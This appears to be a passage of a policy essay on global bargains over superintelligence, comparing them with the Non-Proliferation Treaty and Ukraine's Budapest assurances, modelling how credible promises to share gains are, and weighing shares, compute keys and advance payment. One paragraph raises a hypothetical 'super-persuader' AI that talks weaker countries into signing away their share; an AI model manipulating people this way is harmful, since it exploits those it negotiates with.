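Computing power alone would not help people who cannot get online. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* therefore calls for investment in infrastructure and for programmes to adapt open models to local needs.

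Both sides would have a reason to keep this bargain. A member that broke the rules could lose its access, and if the coalition stopped providing compute, its members would have less reason to cooperate. But the coalition would be sharing only the benefits of today's AI.

### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt to trade restraint for technology, and MIRI hopes its agreement will attract at least as many members. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members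 commit to negotiating "in good faith" towards disarmament.

About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel has not officially confirmed that it does. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. MIRI cites the sanctions that followed as an example of how other countries can respond, but those sanctions did not make North Korea disarm.

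Nuclear weapons have still spread less under the treaty than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also helped, by giving those countries less reason to build their own.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty disagree about whether the nuclear powers kept their promise to disarm. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. The United States and Russia made almost all of these cuts, mostly around the end of the Cold War. Critics point out that all five of the treaty's nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect, and are modernising them. The treaty sets no deadline, which makes a breach hard to prove. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that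 states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as take part in them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

The nuclear powers have a better record on sharing technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and many have bought reactors. But exporters restrict equipment for enriching uranium because it can also make material for bombs, and some members regard this as breaking the bargain. In 2008 the main exporters agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested bombs. A coalition on superintelligence would weaken the incentive to join if it made similar exceptions for powerful outsiders.

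The nuclear powers could share reactors and medical isotopes without becoming less powerful. Giving up their weapons would have ended their special position, and they have not given them up. The builders of a superintelligence might similarly provide cheap medicine for decades while putting off any promise to share control.

### Ukraine's assurances

The founder of YouCongress uses Ukraine as a warning about this kind of bargain. The Soviet breakup left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, though Russia kept control of the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

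The most important of these assurances came from Russia, although the founder describes them as coming from the United States and Europe. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain had agreed to seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they had not promised to fight for Ukraine.

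Keeping the warheads would have been hard, because Ukraine would have had to take control of and maintain them while its economy was collapsing. Giving them up also brought some immediate benefits, including fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money for dismantling missiles. Russia broke its promise about the border two decades later, but it could not take back the fuel Ukraine had already used.

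### Promises after superintelligence

A country that controlled a superintelligence might find it even easier to break a promise. States usually keep expensive promises when breaking them would cost more. In the example with a 5% risk, the builder's country owes the rest of the world about 11 more than it would otherwise give. If breaking the promise would bring sanctions that cost the country 20, it would do better to pay. But if superintelligence made it self-sufficient and safe from attack, sanctions might cost it only 1, much less than the 11 it would save by not paying.

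One reader in *Superintelligence 28*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, expected everyone to support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage, when the winner would be unlikely to share with its rivals. Cass-Beggs and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people are more likely to accept and honour commitments to share if they make them before the gains arrive. Uncertainty about who will win is a good reason to accept a commitment early, but it gives the winner no reason to honour it afterwards.

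If outsiders doubt a promise, they need a larger one. Suppose they expect to get 40 through ordinary trade whatever happens, so they need an extra payment worth about 10.5. The builder must promise 21 if they think there is a 50% chance of being paid, and 42 if they think the chance is 25%. If they think it is below about 17.5%, even a promise of everything the builder's country stood to gain would not be enough. The outsiders would be even worse off if a country willing to break its promise was also willing to stop trading with them.

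The winner might keep more of the gains without breaking its promise. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal and so might get a poor country to sign away its share voluntarily. They suggest that an agreement should perhaps count only if the weaker side had its own qualified AI adviser. That adviser would have to be independent of the winner, which could be hard to arrange if the winner had a monopoly on the most capable AI.

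Owning shares in an AI company would give outsiders a legal right to some of the gains, rather than a promise of future generosity. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that Bostrom prefers property rights to new institutions because they have been tested in practice. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders, including Americans, to resist confiscation. But they might defend their own shares and let a government take those of foreigners. The United States has already shown that it can cut off foreigners' access to an American model within hours. And if the company became more powerful than its own government, no court could force it to pay a dividend.

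Shared control of compute would give outsiders something to bargain with. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where the host country could seize them if the United States broke its side of the deal. Alternatively, several countries could hold cryptographic keys, with the data centres designed to run only while enough of those countries keep sending approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, any six countries could shut the system down by withholding approval, but no smaller group could.

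Bostrom offers this as a way to protect investors. It could also let the countries stop a project that had become too dangerous, so they would have some control over it as well as a share of the gains. It would be most useful before anyone had superintelligence, because afterwards the builder might find a way to remove the locks or manage without those data centres. Spreading the system across more countries would also give thieves more places to steal it from.

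Payment in advance requires much less trust. At a 5% risk, the outsiders would break even if they received 10 before anyone built superintelligence, because they would have it whatever happened next. They would need 21 from a promise of later payment that they thought had a 50% chance of being kept. They could spend an advance payment immediately on hospitals or protection against cyberattacks, and the builder could not easily take it back.

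A builder that paid early would not yet have any gains from superintelligence to share, and the leading developers are already spending enormous sums on data centres. They could give away shares instead of cash, and the recipients could either sell them immediately or keep them and trust the courts to protect their rights. But in this example, 10 is a tenth of everything superintelligence would bring the world. No company or country is likely to hand over that much based on a forecast, so early payment would probably cover only part of what the outsiders needed.
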